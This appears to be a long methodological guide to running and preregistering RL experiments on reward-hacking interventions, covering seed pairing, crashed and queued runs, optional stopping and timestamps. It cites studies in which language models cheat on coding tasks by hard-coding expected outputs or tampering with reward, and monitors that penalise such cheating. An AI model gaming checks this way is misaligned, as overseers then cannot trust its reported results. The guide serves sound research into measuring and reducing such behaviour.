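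Always using an unpaired test on matched seeds avoids this choice but does not guarantee the right error rate. With three seeds and a true r of 0.5, the equal-variance test gives a false positive only 2.1% of the time, which is too cautious. With an r of −0.5, the rate is 9.6%. A negative correlation is less likely but possible. For example, a penalty on hacking can affect what the model learns only after a hack has occurred, so seeds with early hacks might have the highest hack rates in the baseline arm and the lowest in the intervention arm.

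### False pairs and missing partners

Two runs with the same seed can receive very different data. Patterson and colleagues describe an experiment that adds an extra output to a neural network and sets one global seed for the whole program. The larger network uses more random numbers for its initial weights, so the random number generator is in a different state when the program chooses the agent's starting position. The agents with the original and larger networks therefore start in different places, and their data differ from then on. Patterson and colleagues solve this by giving the agent and the environment separate seeds.

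An intervention on a language model could cause the same problem if it draws extra random numbers, for example to choose which responses a monitor checks. The data order and the sampling of attempts then need separate random number generators. Some randomness may also be outside the team's control. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) resets its generators before every test episode so that each method faces the same starting situation, but its language model comes from an outside provider that does not return the same output for the same seed.

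Analysing unrelated runs as pairs reduces the degrees of freedom without any benefit. It also gives the researcher another choice, because the pairing is arbitrary. Three baseline runs and three intervention runs can be paired in six ways. In the constructed data, these pairings give paired p-values from 0.066 to 0.14, though the average reduction is always 18.7 points.

Runs without a partner cause a different problem. Suppose the intervention run for seed 2 had failed. A paired analysis would also have to drop that seed's baseline run, leaving reductions of 21 and 26 points, an average of 23.5. An unpaired analysis would keep all five remaining runs and give 60.0 − 42.5, or 17.5 points. In this case, the choice of method changes the estimated effect as well as its uncertainty. The paired estimate is larger because it excludes seed 2, which had the smallest reduction.

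In Feng and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter experiment, one seed ran out of memory and continued with a different batch layout, so it no longer matched the others. They excluded it before seeing any outcome and reported the exclusion. They also checked that no seed appeared twice and that every run with the penalty had a partner with the same seed.

### One random draw shared by every seed

Matching means sharing random draws between the two arms of one seed. Sharing a draw across seeds is a mistake if the analysis treats them as independent, and this mistake can be hard to notice.

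Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives*, disclose an error of this kind. They simulated a mining settlement in which saboteurs weaken the mine at night and a tribunal later decides what caused each collapse. Warning signs carry a record of the previous reading, which helps the tribunal recognise a sudden change. They made these records available with a probability of 100, 75, 50, 25 or 0%, using ten seeds and 102 verdicts at each setting. The tribunal blamed innocent people 4 times at each of the two highest settings and 39 times at each of the other three.

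Marsden and colleagues state that the position of the apparent sharp step between 75 and 50% is an artefact of the experiment's design. The step appeared in several seeds, but the program used the same key for its random draws in every seed, so the selection of missing records was not independent across seeds. With independent draws, different seeds would have lost different records, and the total would probably have risen more gradually. Later experiments gave each seed its own draws. In one that made physical evidence harder to read, false accusations rose steadily from 4 to 15, 30, 49 and 60. That experiment changed a different kind of evidence, so it does not directly correct the earlier result.

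Suppose the part of the result that varies separately between seeds has variance V, and the shared draw adds variance C. The average over n seeds then has variance

V/n + C.

Running more seeds reduces the error from differences between seeds, but not the error from a shift that all seeds share. The spread between seeds doesn't reveal this shift either, because it changes every result by the same amount. In an RL experiment, this could happen if a team randomly selected one set of training prompts and used it in every run. *WinDOM* avoided this by selecting prompts separately for each seed. A team that keeps one set can still draw conclusions about training on those prompts.

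RL runs that start from the same pretrained model also share its pretraining seed. Chang and colleagues found that the most effective of 91 jailbreak templates stayed the most effective in 67% of comparisons when only the seed of the later safety training changed, but in 27% when the pretraining seed changed. Their models were not trained with RL, but the same reasoning applies. Ten RL runs from one pretrained model can show how an intervention affects that model, but not how it would affect another model pretrained on the same data.

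Test episodes from the same run share its training, so they are not independent. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* therefore averages the three test episodes from each run before calculating uncertainty, which gives ten independent values instead of treating all thirty episodes as independent.

### Deciding before training starts

With ten or more seeds per arm, a team should normally match seeds and plan a paired analysis, since even a weak positive correlation between paired runs makes up for the lost degrees of freedom. It should first check that two runs with the same seed and no intervention produce the same first batch of attempts. If they don't, paired runs may be no more alike than runs with different seeds.

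With three to five seeds and no good estimate of r, the correlation between paired results, it is safer to use different seeds in each arm and compare the arms with Welch's test. Pairing would help only if the correlation were strong, and an exact sign test on so few matched seeds cannot reach significance at the two-sided 0.05 level.

An earlier experiment can justify pairing with so few seeds if it compared similar arms, measured the same behaviour and had enough pairs. For example, an r of 0.9 from ten pairs has a 95% interval that starts at about 0.62, just above the break-even value for three seeds. If the arms have different spreads, the team should compare 2r·s₁·s₀/(s₁² + s₀²) with the break-even value instead of r. The team should record the seeds, the test and the treatment of incomplete pairs before it sees any results from the main experiment.

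## What happens when runs are queued, crashed or left out?

Even with a fixed metric window and a fixed test, the result depends on which runs are included. In the constructed data, only seeds 1 to 3 had finished when the team first looked, and the hack rate over the last 100 steps was 18.7 points lower with the intervention. With all six seeds, the hack rate averaged 333/6 = 55.5% in the baseline arm and 291/6 = 48.5% in the intervention arm. The reduction shrank to 7.0 points, and the equal-variance t-test gave p = 0.30 instead of 0.047. In the three queued seeds, the hack rate was 4.7 points higher with the intervention.

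A team can end up with an unrepresentative set of runs if it reports before the queue is empty, adds seeds when a result is unclear, cancels the queue when the result looks good, drops or restarts crashed runs, or counts earlier pilot runs.

### Reporting before queued runs finish

Reporting results before all queued runs finish does not introduce bias if a deadline sets the time of the analysis and a seed's place in the queue is unrelated to its result. Three seeds then give the same estimate on average as six, only less precisely. Bias arises if the team would have waited for more runs had the early results been disappointing, or if the runs that finish first tend to differ from the rest.

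The first runs to finish could differ from the rest because hacking can change the length of a model's responses, and longer responses take longer to generate. Suppose an intervention has no effect on hacking, and three of six runs in each arm learn to hack. Hacking runs take four hours and the others take three, but the intervention uses a monitor that adds half an hour to every run. After four hours, all six baseline runs have finished, but only the three intervention runs that didn't hack have. If the team compared the finished runs then, it would find hacking in three of six baseline runs and in none of the three intervention runs.

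No published experiment appears to have tested this argument by comparing the hack rates of runs that finished early and late. Some evidence suggests that cheating and honest answers differ in length, but not always in the same direction. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) labelled programming attempts by Qwen3-8B as honest or cheating, where cheating included hard-coding the expected outputs. Among attempts that passed the visible tests, a cheating answer was longer than an honest answer to the same problem about 25% of the time when the model could edit the tests, and about 62% of the time when it could not.

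A team can avoid the problem by analysing runs in the order it submitted them. If it needs an early result from three seeds, it should name the three in advance and wait for those, even if others finish sooner.

### Adding seeds or cancelling the queue

Suppose a team accepts an intervention if the hack rate is lower with it on each of the first three seeds. If the seeds don't all agree, the team trains three more and accepts the intervention if at least five of the six favour it. This gives the team two chances to accept the intervention, even though each rule seems strict on its own.

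If the intervention does nothing, each seed favours it with probability 1/2, and six seeds can produce 64 equally likely patterns. The first three seeds all favour the intervention in 8 of them. At least five of the six seeds favour it in 7 patterns, but 4 of those are already counted in the 8. The team therefore errs in 11 of 64 cases, or 17%, compared with 12.5% for the three-seed rule alone and 11% for the six-seed rule alone.

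The constructed data would pass either rule, since the hack rate is lower with the intervention for every seed except seed 4. But the rules count only the direction of the differences, not their size, and seed 4's hack rate is 23 points higher with the intervention.

The false-positive rate keeps rising as a team tests its accumulating data more often. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated the increase in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (1969). The figures below are for normally distributed data with a known spread, tested at .05 after each equal-sized batch.

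| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8.3% |
| 3 | 10.7% |
| 5 | 14.2% |
| 10 | 19.3% |

The false-positive rate rises more slowly with each additional look at the results, because successive looks share most of their data, but it never stops rising. A team that kept adding seeds and retesting would eventually get a significant result even if the intervention had no effect.

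Cancelling queued runs when the early results look good is like adding seeds when they look poor. Either way, the experiment stops after a good result and continues after a poor one. Cancelling may feel more innocent because it saves computing time and adds no data.

Cancelling queued runs when early results look good can exaggerate an intervention's effect. Suppose an intervention does nothing and the hack rate has a standard deviation of 10 points across runs. A team has three finished runs and three queued runs per arm, and cancels the queued runs if the average hack rate so far is at least 10 points lower with the intervention. The team would cancel in about 11% of experiments and report an average reduction of 14 points in those. If the queued runs had finished, the average reduction in the same experiments would have been 7 points, because the new runs would show no reduction on average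 and make up half the data.

Adding seeds can be sound if the choice of new runs doesn't depend on which comparison looked weak. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) first reported three seeds, then added six more for each of five methods in all four test environments, and disclosed that the six were added later. The paper pools all nine seeds. Analysing the six new seeds separately would also have given a test that the first results could not have influenced.

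The same principle applies to training existing runs for longer. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes a test of whether an easier problem set had reduced hacking or only delayed it beyond step 400. The researchers extended every run on that set to 800 steps, not just those that looked unfinished, and found almost no change.

### Two results that changed with more seeds

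The most fully documented case of a result changing with more seeds concerns game-playing, not safety. In *LocusRL*, Luan, Xin and colleagues (2026) trained the small language model Qwen2.5-3B to play Connect Four. One arm used only game outcomes as the training signal, and the other added a second language model's scores for individual moves.

With three seeds and 60 games per seed, the model won 75 of 180 games without the extra scores and 65 of 180 with them, a deficit of 5.56 percentage points. The deficit was 16.67 points in the first seed, and the other two seeds showed no difference.

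Luan and colleagues then trained seven more seeds and played 180 games with each model.

| Batch | Effect of the extra scores on the win rate, by seed (points) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| First three seeds | −16.67, 0, 0 | −5.56 |
| Seven added seeds | +15.56, 0, +16.67, −16.67, −17.22, 0, 0 | −0.24 |

The results from the seven added seeds average −0.24 points with a standard deviation of 13.5. An ordinary 95% interval runs from about −13 to +12, so the results do not rule out an effect of the scores. Three seeds could have established little, since 22 of the 35 ways to pick three of these seven give an average at least 5 points above or below zero.

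A test for matched outcomes that counted games instead of seeds nevertheless gave p = .00195 for the first batch, because ten pairs of games had different winners and the model without the extra scores won all ten. But those ten pairs were move-for-move copies of a single pair. The model trained with the extra scores had repeatedly proposed a column that was already full, and the program then made a default move that missed an immediate win. A sign test on the three seeds gives p = 1.

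The seed with the deficit was also the only one whose two models had different version labels for the evaluation software. When Luan and colleagues later replayed the saved models from all ten seeds under identical conditions, the models won 131 of 200 games without the scores and 125 with them. The team also found that the original training had imitated a teacher program's moves, weighted by reward, rather than using the kind of RL they had described. Throughout, they report the first three seeds and the added seven separately, so readers can see how the added seeds changed the initial result.

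A similar reversal appears in a paper on reward hacking, which does not discuss it. Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems and penalised responses that a monitor judged to be cheating. They compared two monitors. HACKTRACE reads the model's internal activity while it writes code, and a self-report probe reads that activity after the model is asked whether it answered truthfully. They measured the share of passing solutions that cheated. The results for a moderate penalty appear in two tables, one with four seeds per arm and the other with eight.

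| Seeds per arm | Cheating with the HACKTRACE penalty | Cheating with the self-report penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.0% | 2.8% |
| 8 | 2.4% | 15.5% |

The self-report penalty looks slightly better than HACKTRACE with four seeds but much worse with eight. If the eight seeds include the four, the other four must have averaged about 1% cheating with HACKTRACE and 28% with the self-report penalty. The four-seed interval for the difference ran from −0.6 to +3.1 points, far from the eight-seed difference of −13.1. A few bad runs under the self-report penalty could explain this if none of them were among the first four seeds.

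Nothing in either paper suggests that the researchers stopped or continued because they liked a result. There seems to be no documented case of this in an RL safety experiment, which is unsurprising because teams seldom report cancelling queued runs.

### Crashed, collapsed and restarted runs

Suppose a team starts five intervention runs. Three finish without learning to hack, and two crash. The team could report that none of three runs hacked, but up to two of the five might have learned to hack if all had finished. If four of five baseline runs learned to hack, the intervention arm would have fewer hacking runs even in that worst case. If only two baseline runs did, the worst case would be a tie, and the experiment could not rule out that the intervention made no difference.

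The same approach works for average hack rates, though the bounds are wider. Suppose the intervention runs for seeds 4 and 5 in the constructed data had crashed. Those runs had the two highest hack rates in their arm, 58% and 60%. The remaining four average 43.3%, so leaving out the crashed runs would raise the reported reduction from 7.0 to 12.3 points. Assigning both runs a hack rate of 0% gives a reduction of 26.7 points, and assigning both 100% gives an increase of 6.7 points. An honest report would give that range, or at least not hide it.

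Worst-case bounds can seem excessive, because many crashes come from a faulty machine and have nothing to do with the model. Leaving out such runs costs precision but does not bias the result. But a model's behaviour can also cause a crash, for example if it writes programs that never stop or responses so long that the computer runs out of memory. Suppose half of all runs learn to hack, and 40% of hacking runs crash but only 10% of the others. Among the runs that finish, the share that hack is

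(0.5 × 0.6)/(0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 40%.

If these crashes happen only in the intervention arm, an intervention that has no effect will seem to reduce the share of hacking runs from 50% to 40%.

A run whose performance collapses during training has still produced a result, often an important one, and is different from a run that crashed. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained very small networks on single-digit multiplication with a checker that also accepted certain wrong answers. They measured the share of rewarded answers that were wrong. In the condition where every problem accepted the same wrong answer, this share averaged 0.160 across ten seeds after training, up from 0.128 before. One seed had collapsed, apparently the one that ended at 0.56. Excluding that value would lower the average to about 0.114 and turn a small increase in hacking into a small decrease.

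Some outcome measures drop collapsed runs automatically. When Jiang and colleagues continued ten of their runs with a strong self-report penalty to step 360, the models left the solution file empty in 90% of attempts on average. Seven of the runs had no passing solutions, so the share of passing solutions that cheat is undefined for them, and an average of that share can cover only the other three. Jiang and colleagues also report honest passing solutions as a share of all attempts. That figure fell to 2%, which shows that the absence of cheating did not mean the penalty was working well.

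Restarting a crashed run from the beginning may not recover the missing result, because a run can end differently even with the same seed. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) trained agents with the help of a learned model of their environment, and five of eight runs with identical code collapsed. One seed collapsed to a final score of −31.9 on one type of graphics processor but reached +157.6 on another. The rate at which Feng and colleagues' language models admitted failure also varied widely between processors.

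A restart is therefore a new draw, and choosing which runs to restart can bias the results. If five in eight runs collapse and the team restarts each collapsed run once, the share of successful runs rises from 3/8, or 38%, to 1 − (5/8)², or 61%. If a team restarts intervention runs that "went wrong" by hacking, the measured hack rate will fall even if the intervention has no effect. Resuming from the last checkpoint is safer if the team has also saved the state of the random number generators and uses the same type of hardware.

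When a run can't be resumed, a replacement rule fixed in advance stops a team from trying seeds until it likes the result. *Program Distillation* (2026), which compares game-playing programs, uses such a rule for test episodes that time out or enter an infinite loop. The first failed seed becomes seed 100000, the next 100001, and so on. The rule replaced three seeds in Atari Pong. The paper attributes the failures to the environment, not to the programs under test. But it assigns each program replacements based on that program's own failures, so the programs may influence which episodes fail. The lost episodes may therefore still differ from the rest, even though the rule prevents picking among new seeds.

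### Selected runs and pilot runs

A team may also leave out finished runs, perhaps because some used an early version of the code or had an odd learning curve. If it trains six intervention runs and reports the three with the lowest hack rates, the arm's average falls by about 0.7 standard deviations, assuming a normal distribution. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the intervention looks 7 points better than it is. If the team also reports only the three baseline runs with the highest hack rates out of six, the difference between the arms is overstated by 14 points.

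In the constructed data, the first three intervention runs to finish happen to have the lowest hack rates of the six. They average 41.3%, compared with 48.5% for all six. The early report gives the same intervention average as picking the best three runs would, even though nobody selected them. This accounts for 7.2 of the 11.7 points by which the effect shrinks. The other 4.5 come from the baseline arm, where the first three runs had higher hack rates on average than the last three.

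Counting pilot runs in the final results is a less obvious kind of selection. A team usually tries an intervention on one or two runs before running a full experiment, and continues only if the pilot looks promising. Suppose it trains one pair of runs, continues if the hack rate is lower with the intervention, then trains two more pairs and counts all three. If the intervention does nothing, all three pairs will still show a lower hack rate in 1/4 of the experiments that continue, instead of the 1/8 expected without this selection, because the team continues only when the first pair does. With a standard deviation of 10 points in each arm, the pilot pair in these experiments shows an average reduction of 11.3 points, which adds 3.8 points to the average of the three.

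Feng and colleagues' pilot found a much larger effect than the experiments that followed. Adding its three pairs to the 15 new ones would have raised the estimate from about 5 points to about 7. The bias from including a pilot is smaller when the main experiment is large, but with three to five seeds per arm, a pilot can be a third of the data. The simplest solution is to report pilot runs separately, though one study reused a pilot run despite being registered.

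### Accounting for every run

Readers can judge all of these problems more easily if they know how many runs the team launched and what happened to each. A short table is enough to show this. For each arm, it gives the number of runs launched, finished, still queued, crashed, restarted and excluded, with the reason for each exclusion and whether the team had seen the run's result before excluding it. At the first analysis of the constructed data, the table would show six runs launched per arm, three finished and three still queued, so readers would know to wait for the queued runs before believing the 18.7 points.

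Li and colleagues had more than ten seeds in one condition because they had started to raise the number for every condition but had not finished. They used ten seeds per condition regardless of the results, and disclosed the extra runs. Using all the runs in that one condition would probably have done little harm, but readers would have had to trust that the extra seeds were not added because of a disappointing result.

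In one comparison, Jiang and colleagues trained 16 seeds with each penalty but had test results for only 11. They explain that they added regular testing after launching the first runs, so whether a seed had results depended on when it was launched. They also compared the seeds with and without test results on a measure they had for every run, the share of passing solutions during training that cheated. Under HACKTRACE, this share was 2.2% for the seeds without test results and 2.9% for those with them. Under the self-report penalty, it was 2.3% and 2.5%. This makes a large bias unlikely, though it can't prove that the missing test results would have been similar.

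Accounting for every run makes selection visible, but fixing the number of runs in advance prevents much of it. Before training, the team lists the seeds for each arm and decides what will count as a technical failure. It analyses the results only when every listed run has finished or failed. This works with three seeds as well as with thirty. The drawback is that the team must finish runs it no longer finds interesting, and can respond to an unclear result only by running a new experiment.

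### Stopping early at a known error rate

Clinical trials face a stronger form of this problem, since patients may be receiving a treatment that the data already suggest is worse. Statisticians have therefore developed ways to look early without raising the overall false-positive rate. Each look uses up part of the 5% allowed for the whole trial. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson’s 1974 article on sequential analysis* describes one of McPherson's examples, in which testing at .05 on each of ten looks gave a false-positive rate of nearly 20%, and lowering the threshold to .0107 at each look brought it back to 5%. McPherson also insisted that the protocol specify the number and timing of the looks in advance.

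*AdaStop* (Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2023) adapted this approach to RL. A team chooses a batch size N and a maximum number of looks K. After each batch of N runs per arm, it performs a permutation test on all the runs so far, which uses 0.05/K of the allowance. It stops if the test is significant and otherwise trains another batch, up to N × K runs per arm. In one comparison with batches of five and a maximum of 30 runs per arm, the test found a significant difference between two algorithms on the Half-Cheetah running task after only five runs each. On the Hopper task, the comparison of the same two algorithms used all 30 runs each without finding a significant difference.

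That first stop was only just possible, because the smallest p-value from five runs per arm is 2/252, or 0.0079, and the threshold at each of the six looks is 0.05/6, or 0.0083. With smaller batches, stopping at the first look is impossible. Mathieu and colleagues recommend that N × K be at least 30 and warn that very small batches can give wrong results. With few runs, their guarantee covers only whether the two arms' results have the same distribution, not whether they have the same average.

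A team with fewer than ten runs per arm can still plan one early look if it divides its error allowance unevenly between the early and final analyses. For example, it could look after five runs per arm and stop only if the arms' results do not overlap, which uses 0.008 of the allowance. Otherwise, it would complete nine runs per arm and require an exact permutation p-value of at most 0.042. The total error rate is then at most 5%. This plan can save eight of 18 runs when an effect is very large and has little downside when it is not. With six runs or fewer per arm, an early look is rarely worthwhile.

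A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one computed after each new run, with a 95% chance that *all* of them contain the true effect. The team can therefore check the results after every run, stop for any reason or add seeds later, and the current interval remains valid. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid only at one planned sample size.

This freedom makes the intervals wider. With six runs per arm and a known standard deviation of 10 points in each arm, an ordinary interval extends 11.3 points either side of the estimate. A standard confidence sequence extends about 17.5 points, even if the team tunes it to be narrowest at six runs. With so few runs, however, the standard deviation is usually unknown. A simple sequence that assumes only that hack rates lie between 0 and 100% extends about 88 points either side, so it could not have confirmed even the 79-point reduction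 in *Steering RL Training*. Newer methods narrow the interval by estimating the spread from the data, but six runs provide little information about the spread.

Mathieu and colleagues object similarly to sequential tests built on such general bounds. They add that tests designed for one result at a time suit RL poorly because teams often train several runs in parallel. Confidence sequences become practical with a few dozen runs per arm. Fewer are enough if many earlier baseline runs show how much results vary and the intervention arm varies no more than the baseline. With fewer than ten runs per arm, most teams will do better to fix the number of runs in advance and account for each one.

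## What should a preregistration for such an experiment contain?

A preregistration should be a single document, written before the team has seen any results, that specifies the number of runs, the metric window, the pairing, the statistical test and the treatment of crashes. Any of these choices left open can change the outcome. The document is detailed enough if a stranger would reach the same verdict as the team from it and the finished runs alone.

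Vaccaro's preregistration template for experiments that prompt finished models has entries for exact model versions, the full text of every prompt, exclusion rules, the statistical test and a history of pilot tests. An RL experiment also needs entries for the seeds, the metric window, the hardware and any runs that fail to finish.

### The hypothesis and the measurement

A hypothesis should name the intervention, the comparison, the behaviour and the direction, as in "the penalty lowers the hack rate compared with training without it". "The penalty improves safety" is too vague, because some measure will nearly always support it. A numerical threshold makes the hypothesis more precise. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) tests ways of reducing reward hacking by checking some answers with a stronger verifier. Before 16 of their training runs, the researchers predicted whether the hack rate late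 in training would be below 2%, which they called suppression, or at least 10%. Thirteen predictions held. One run that they expected to show suppression ended at 2.19%. They could easily have called it a success if they had not set the threshold, but they reported that it fell just short.

The smallest effect of interest is the smallest reduction that would make the intervention worth using. It depends on costs rather than statistics, since an intervention that doubles the price of training has to achieve a larger reduction than one that is free. The team needs this figure to choose the number of runs and to decide what to conclude if the effect is real but tiny.

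The primary metric reduces each run to one number, so the registration has to specify which responses count as hacks, what program detects them, how many responses the team samples and which steps it averages over. The registration can list other measures as secondary if they cannot change the verdict. These should include performance on the intended task, since a model that has learned nothing also has a low hack rate.

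### The runs

A team can register any seeds that nobody has trained with before, because a seed's value doesn't predict how its run will turn out. But readers cannot tell whether the team tried twenty seeds and then registered the best six. *TypedCSIP* (2026), a study of a classifier for Chinese legislation, addressed this by computing its 18 seeds and 12 backup seeds from the hash of an earlier registration, excluding every seed already used. An RL team could do the same with a few lines of code.

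The pairing rule states whether the analysis compares runs within seeds, and what happens to a run whose partner is missing. The team should plan only as many runs as it can afford to finish. In *When the harness decides success* (2026), which tests AI agents on games, the researchers dropped the planned second run of every configuration after a cost review, when they already knew some of the results. They had registered a three-game fallback but did not use it. They disclosed all this and the resulting loss of statistical power.

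The team should define a technical failure by signs that anyone can check without looking at the hack rate, such as a lost connection or a full disk. It should also state whether it will resume or restart a crashed run, and how the analysis will treat a run that never finishes. The stopping rule should state what the team may look at while runs are in progress. The plan in *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) allows only checks on job health and for missing or damaged files until all results are in.

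If the planned runs give an unclear answer, the team can register a new experiment. For example, *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026), which tested a memory aid for a coding agent, registered 50 further tasks with a separate primary test after seeing the results on 48 pairs.

The preregistration should state the type of processor, the library versions and how the program divides each batch, because Feng and colleagues found that rounding alone can change the course of a run. Both runs of a matched pair should use the same set-up.

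### The test and the verdict

A registration should name the exact test, the unit of analysis, the threshold and whether the test is two-sided. Attaching the analysis script is even better. In *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried every script on positive and negative controls before using it on real results. A script that finds an effect in the negative controls needs to be fixed.

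A preregistration should contain a verdict rule that assigns a conclusion to every possible result, including unwelcome ones. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) shows how easily a team can write a rule under which no result counts against its thesis. The first draft of one amendment treated a positive difference as confirmation, no difference as leaving the question open, and a negative difference as evidence of a broader kind of reward hacking. The researchers locked a version in which a difference of −5 points or lower counted against their specific claim.

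Shin and colleagues also set numeric criteria for their verdicts before running any evaluation games. They had trained a small model to play the video game Doom by imitating a scripted player, and wanted to improve it by retraining it on situations from its own play. They would call this a failure if the 95% interval for the improvement reached zero. Strong success required, among other things, a remaining gap to the scripted player of at most 2 points. Anything else was a partial success. Shooting accuracy rose by 4.1 points, with an interval from 2.3 to 5.9, but a gap of 4.5 points remained, so they had to report a partial success.

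That verdict also depended on the choice of interval. The rule used an interval based on variation between games. The interval based on five repeated evaluation sessions ran from −0.4 to 8.8 points, which would have meant failure. Neither interval covers variation between training seeds, though a model trained with a second seed later improved by a similar amount.

### Pilot history and amendments

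The pilot history lists what the team tried before settling on the plan. For each pilot run, it should give the seed, the result and any choice the result influenced. Vaccaro notes that testing fifteen versions of a prompt before registering one is often legitimate, but that readers need to know about it because the team may have picked the version that gave the expected result.

An amendment is a dated change to the plan, and its most important detail is what the team knew when writing it. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* therefore has a table of amendments with a column for the evidence that existed at the time. *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026) labels each part of its design as original, added later or interpreted in retrospect.

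### A sample registration

The team in the constructed example could have registered the following before training.

Constructed registration

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The intervention lowers the hack rate compared with the baseline. |
| Smallest effect of interest | A reduction of 10 percentage points. |
| Primary metric and window | Share of responses that the attached detector flags as hacks, averaged over steps 301 to 400. |
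| Secondary measures | Hack rate over the whole run; share of tasks solved honestly. Neither can change the verdict. |
| Seeds | 1 to 6 in both arms, none used before. |
| Pairing | Runs with the same seed form a pair. |
| Number of runs | Twelve, six per arm. |
| Crashes and reruns | Resume from the last checkpoint. If that is impossible, restart once with the same seed. Collapsed runs count. If a run never finishes, compute the verdict with its hack rate set to 0% and then to 100%. If the two verdicts differ, the result is inconclusive. |
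| Stopping | Nobody looks at hack rates until all twelve runs have finished or failed for good. No added or cancelled runs. |
| Hardware and software | One type of graphics processor; attached list of library versions and batch settings. |
| Test | Two-sided paired t-test with a 95% interval for the average reduction. |
| Verdict | *Supported*: average reduction of at least 10 points and an interval entirely above zero. *Harmful*: interval entirely below zero. *Too small to matter*: interval entirely below 10 points, but not entirely below zero. *Inconclusive*: anything else. |
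| Pilot history | Two baseline runs, seeds 101 and 102, to check that hacking appears before step 300. Not counted in the results. |
| Amendments | Dated, with the reason and a list of the results already seen. |

The reductions in the six constructed pairs are 21, 9, 26, −23, 6 and 3 points. They average 7.0 points, with an interval from about −11 to 25, so the verdict is "inconclusive". The first three seeds averaged an 18.7-point reduction, but the team could not have reported that as its result because half the runs were still queued.

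The plan uses a paired test because the arms share seeds. With six pairs and equally variable arms, pairing makes the test more sensitive only if the correlation between paired results is above about 0.25. A team that expects a weaker correlation could instead register twelve different seeds, six per arm, and Welch's test.

Writing the rule down also lets the team check whether the experiment is worth running. If each arm has a standard deviation of 10 points and results within each pair are uncorrelated, this plan would detect a true reduction of 20 points nearly 80% of the time, but a true reduction of 10 points only about a quarter of the time.

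### What a file hash or time stamp proves

A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents. With a standard method such as SHA-256, changing a single character in the file gives a different hash. If a team publishes the hash first and the file later, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the file has not changed.

A hash contains no date, however. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), an RL study of agents that tamper with their own reward, explains that readers can check its released files against the published hashes, but that only the researchers' own records show when the files were locked.

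An outside party can supply the date. The Open Science Framework, a public registry, time-stamps each registration and keeps earlier versions when researchers revise it. Time-stamping authorities that follow the RFC 3161 standard sign a hash of the file together with the time, so the file can stay private. A team can also upload the plan to a public code repository, whose operator logs the upload.

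A timestamp from the team's own computer is weaker evidence than one from an external registry. In *Scientific Agents* (2026), the only evidence that the plan came before the first main run was the researchers' own log and a file date about 35 minutes before the run. The paper therefore calls the plan an analysis plan and not an external registration. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026) lists when the researchers saved each plan in their version history and when they uploaded it. It notes that they uploaded one amendment a day after saving it.

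Even a perfect time stamp proves only that the file existed by a certain moment. The team might already have run the experiment, or registered several conflicting plans to show only the one that worked. *One Run Is Not Enough* fixed the final form of its primary measure five minutes before saving its first results to the project's history. The record shows the order of those two events, but not what anyone had seen in between. In Vaccaro's template, researchers are asked to confirm that data collection has not begun, which at least makes a false statement more damaging to their reputation.

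RL teams can prevent favourable seeds from being picked before registration by calculating their seeds from a public random number published after the preregistration's time stamp. They could still have run the same comparison on other seeds beforehand, so they would also need to disclose their pilot runs.

### A worked case: "Luck Is Not Skill"

In *Luck Is Not Skill*, Sakib (2026) registered an experiment of almost exactly the size discussed here, though it is not a safety study. Sakib trains a 2-billion-parameter language model to use tools in a simulated back office to change addresses, cancel orders and issue refunds.

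The experiment uses GRPO, so when a tool happens to fail in one attempt at a task but not in another, the comparison between them partly reflects luck. To test whether the model learns better with shared faults, Sakib compared an arm where all eight attempts at a task faced the same random faults with an arm where each attempt had its own. In one condition, tools failed at random, and in the other, the grader marked 10% of correct results as failures.

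Each condition compared the two arms on three matched seeds, which makes twelve runs. Two more runs were trained without faults for reference. Sakib started thirteen of the fourteen runs after freezing the registration and having two authorities time-stamp its hash.

The primary measure was the area under the learning curve, calculated as a weighted average of the success rate at six points in training. Sharing faults counted as a benefit only if it raised this area by at least 0.03 on average, raised it for every seed, and did not lower final success. The table shows results for the shared-fault arm minus those for the other arm.

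| Condition and measure | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool faults, area under the curve | +0.054 | −0.002 | +0.059 | +0.037 |
| Tool faults, final success (points) | +4.0 | +1.0 | +10.2 | +5.1 |
| Wrong grades, area under the curve | +0.001 | +0.020 | −0.013 | +0.003 |
| Wrong grades, final success (points) | +0.3 | +2.7 | +1.2 | +1.4 |

Both conditions failed the criterion. Without the registration, Sakib could have chosen final success as the measure afterwards and reported a clear improvement, with all six differences positive and an average gain of 5 points under tool faults. Instead, Sakib reports both criteria as missed.

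The two measures provide about equally strong evidence under tool faults, since a paired t-test on the three differences gives p ≈ 0.20 for each. The result missed the criterion because of a difference of −0.002 for one seed, which is well within the noise of testing on 64 tasks. A rule that requires every seed to agree is also hard to pass. If the true average gain were 0.037 and the differences had the standard deviation seen here, all three would be positive in only about 64% of experiments. Missing the criterion therefore does not show that sharing faults is useless, and Sakib does not claim that it does.

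Another registered criterion passed on equally weak evidence. On tasks where the first attempt at every change failed, the shared-fault arm had to lead by at least 5 points on average during training and lead for every seed. It led by 5.4 points, but the 95% interval ran from −1.0 to 12.2. The rule set a minimum for the estimate but did not limit its uncertainty. Sharing faults also made the training updates less noisy at all eight checkpoints tested, as Sakib had predicted, but less noisy updates don't necessarily lead to faster learning.

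The plan should specify the hardware, as one repeated run shows. Sakib trained the shared-fault arm with seed 1 under wrong grades on two types of graphics processor. The area under the curve was 0.852 on one and 0.902 on the other, a gap of 0.050, which is far larger than the average effect of 0.003 in that condition. Sakib counted the run that used the same processor type as the run it was paired with, and reported the other separately. Counting the other run instead would have raised the average effect to about 0.019, still below the criterion.

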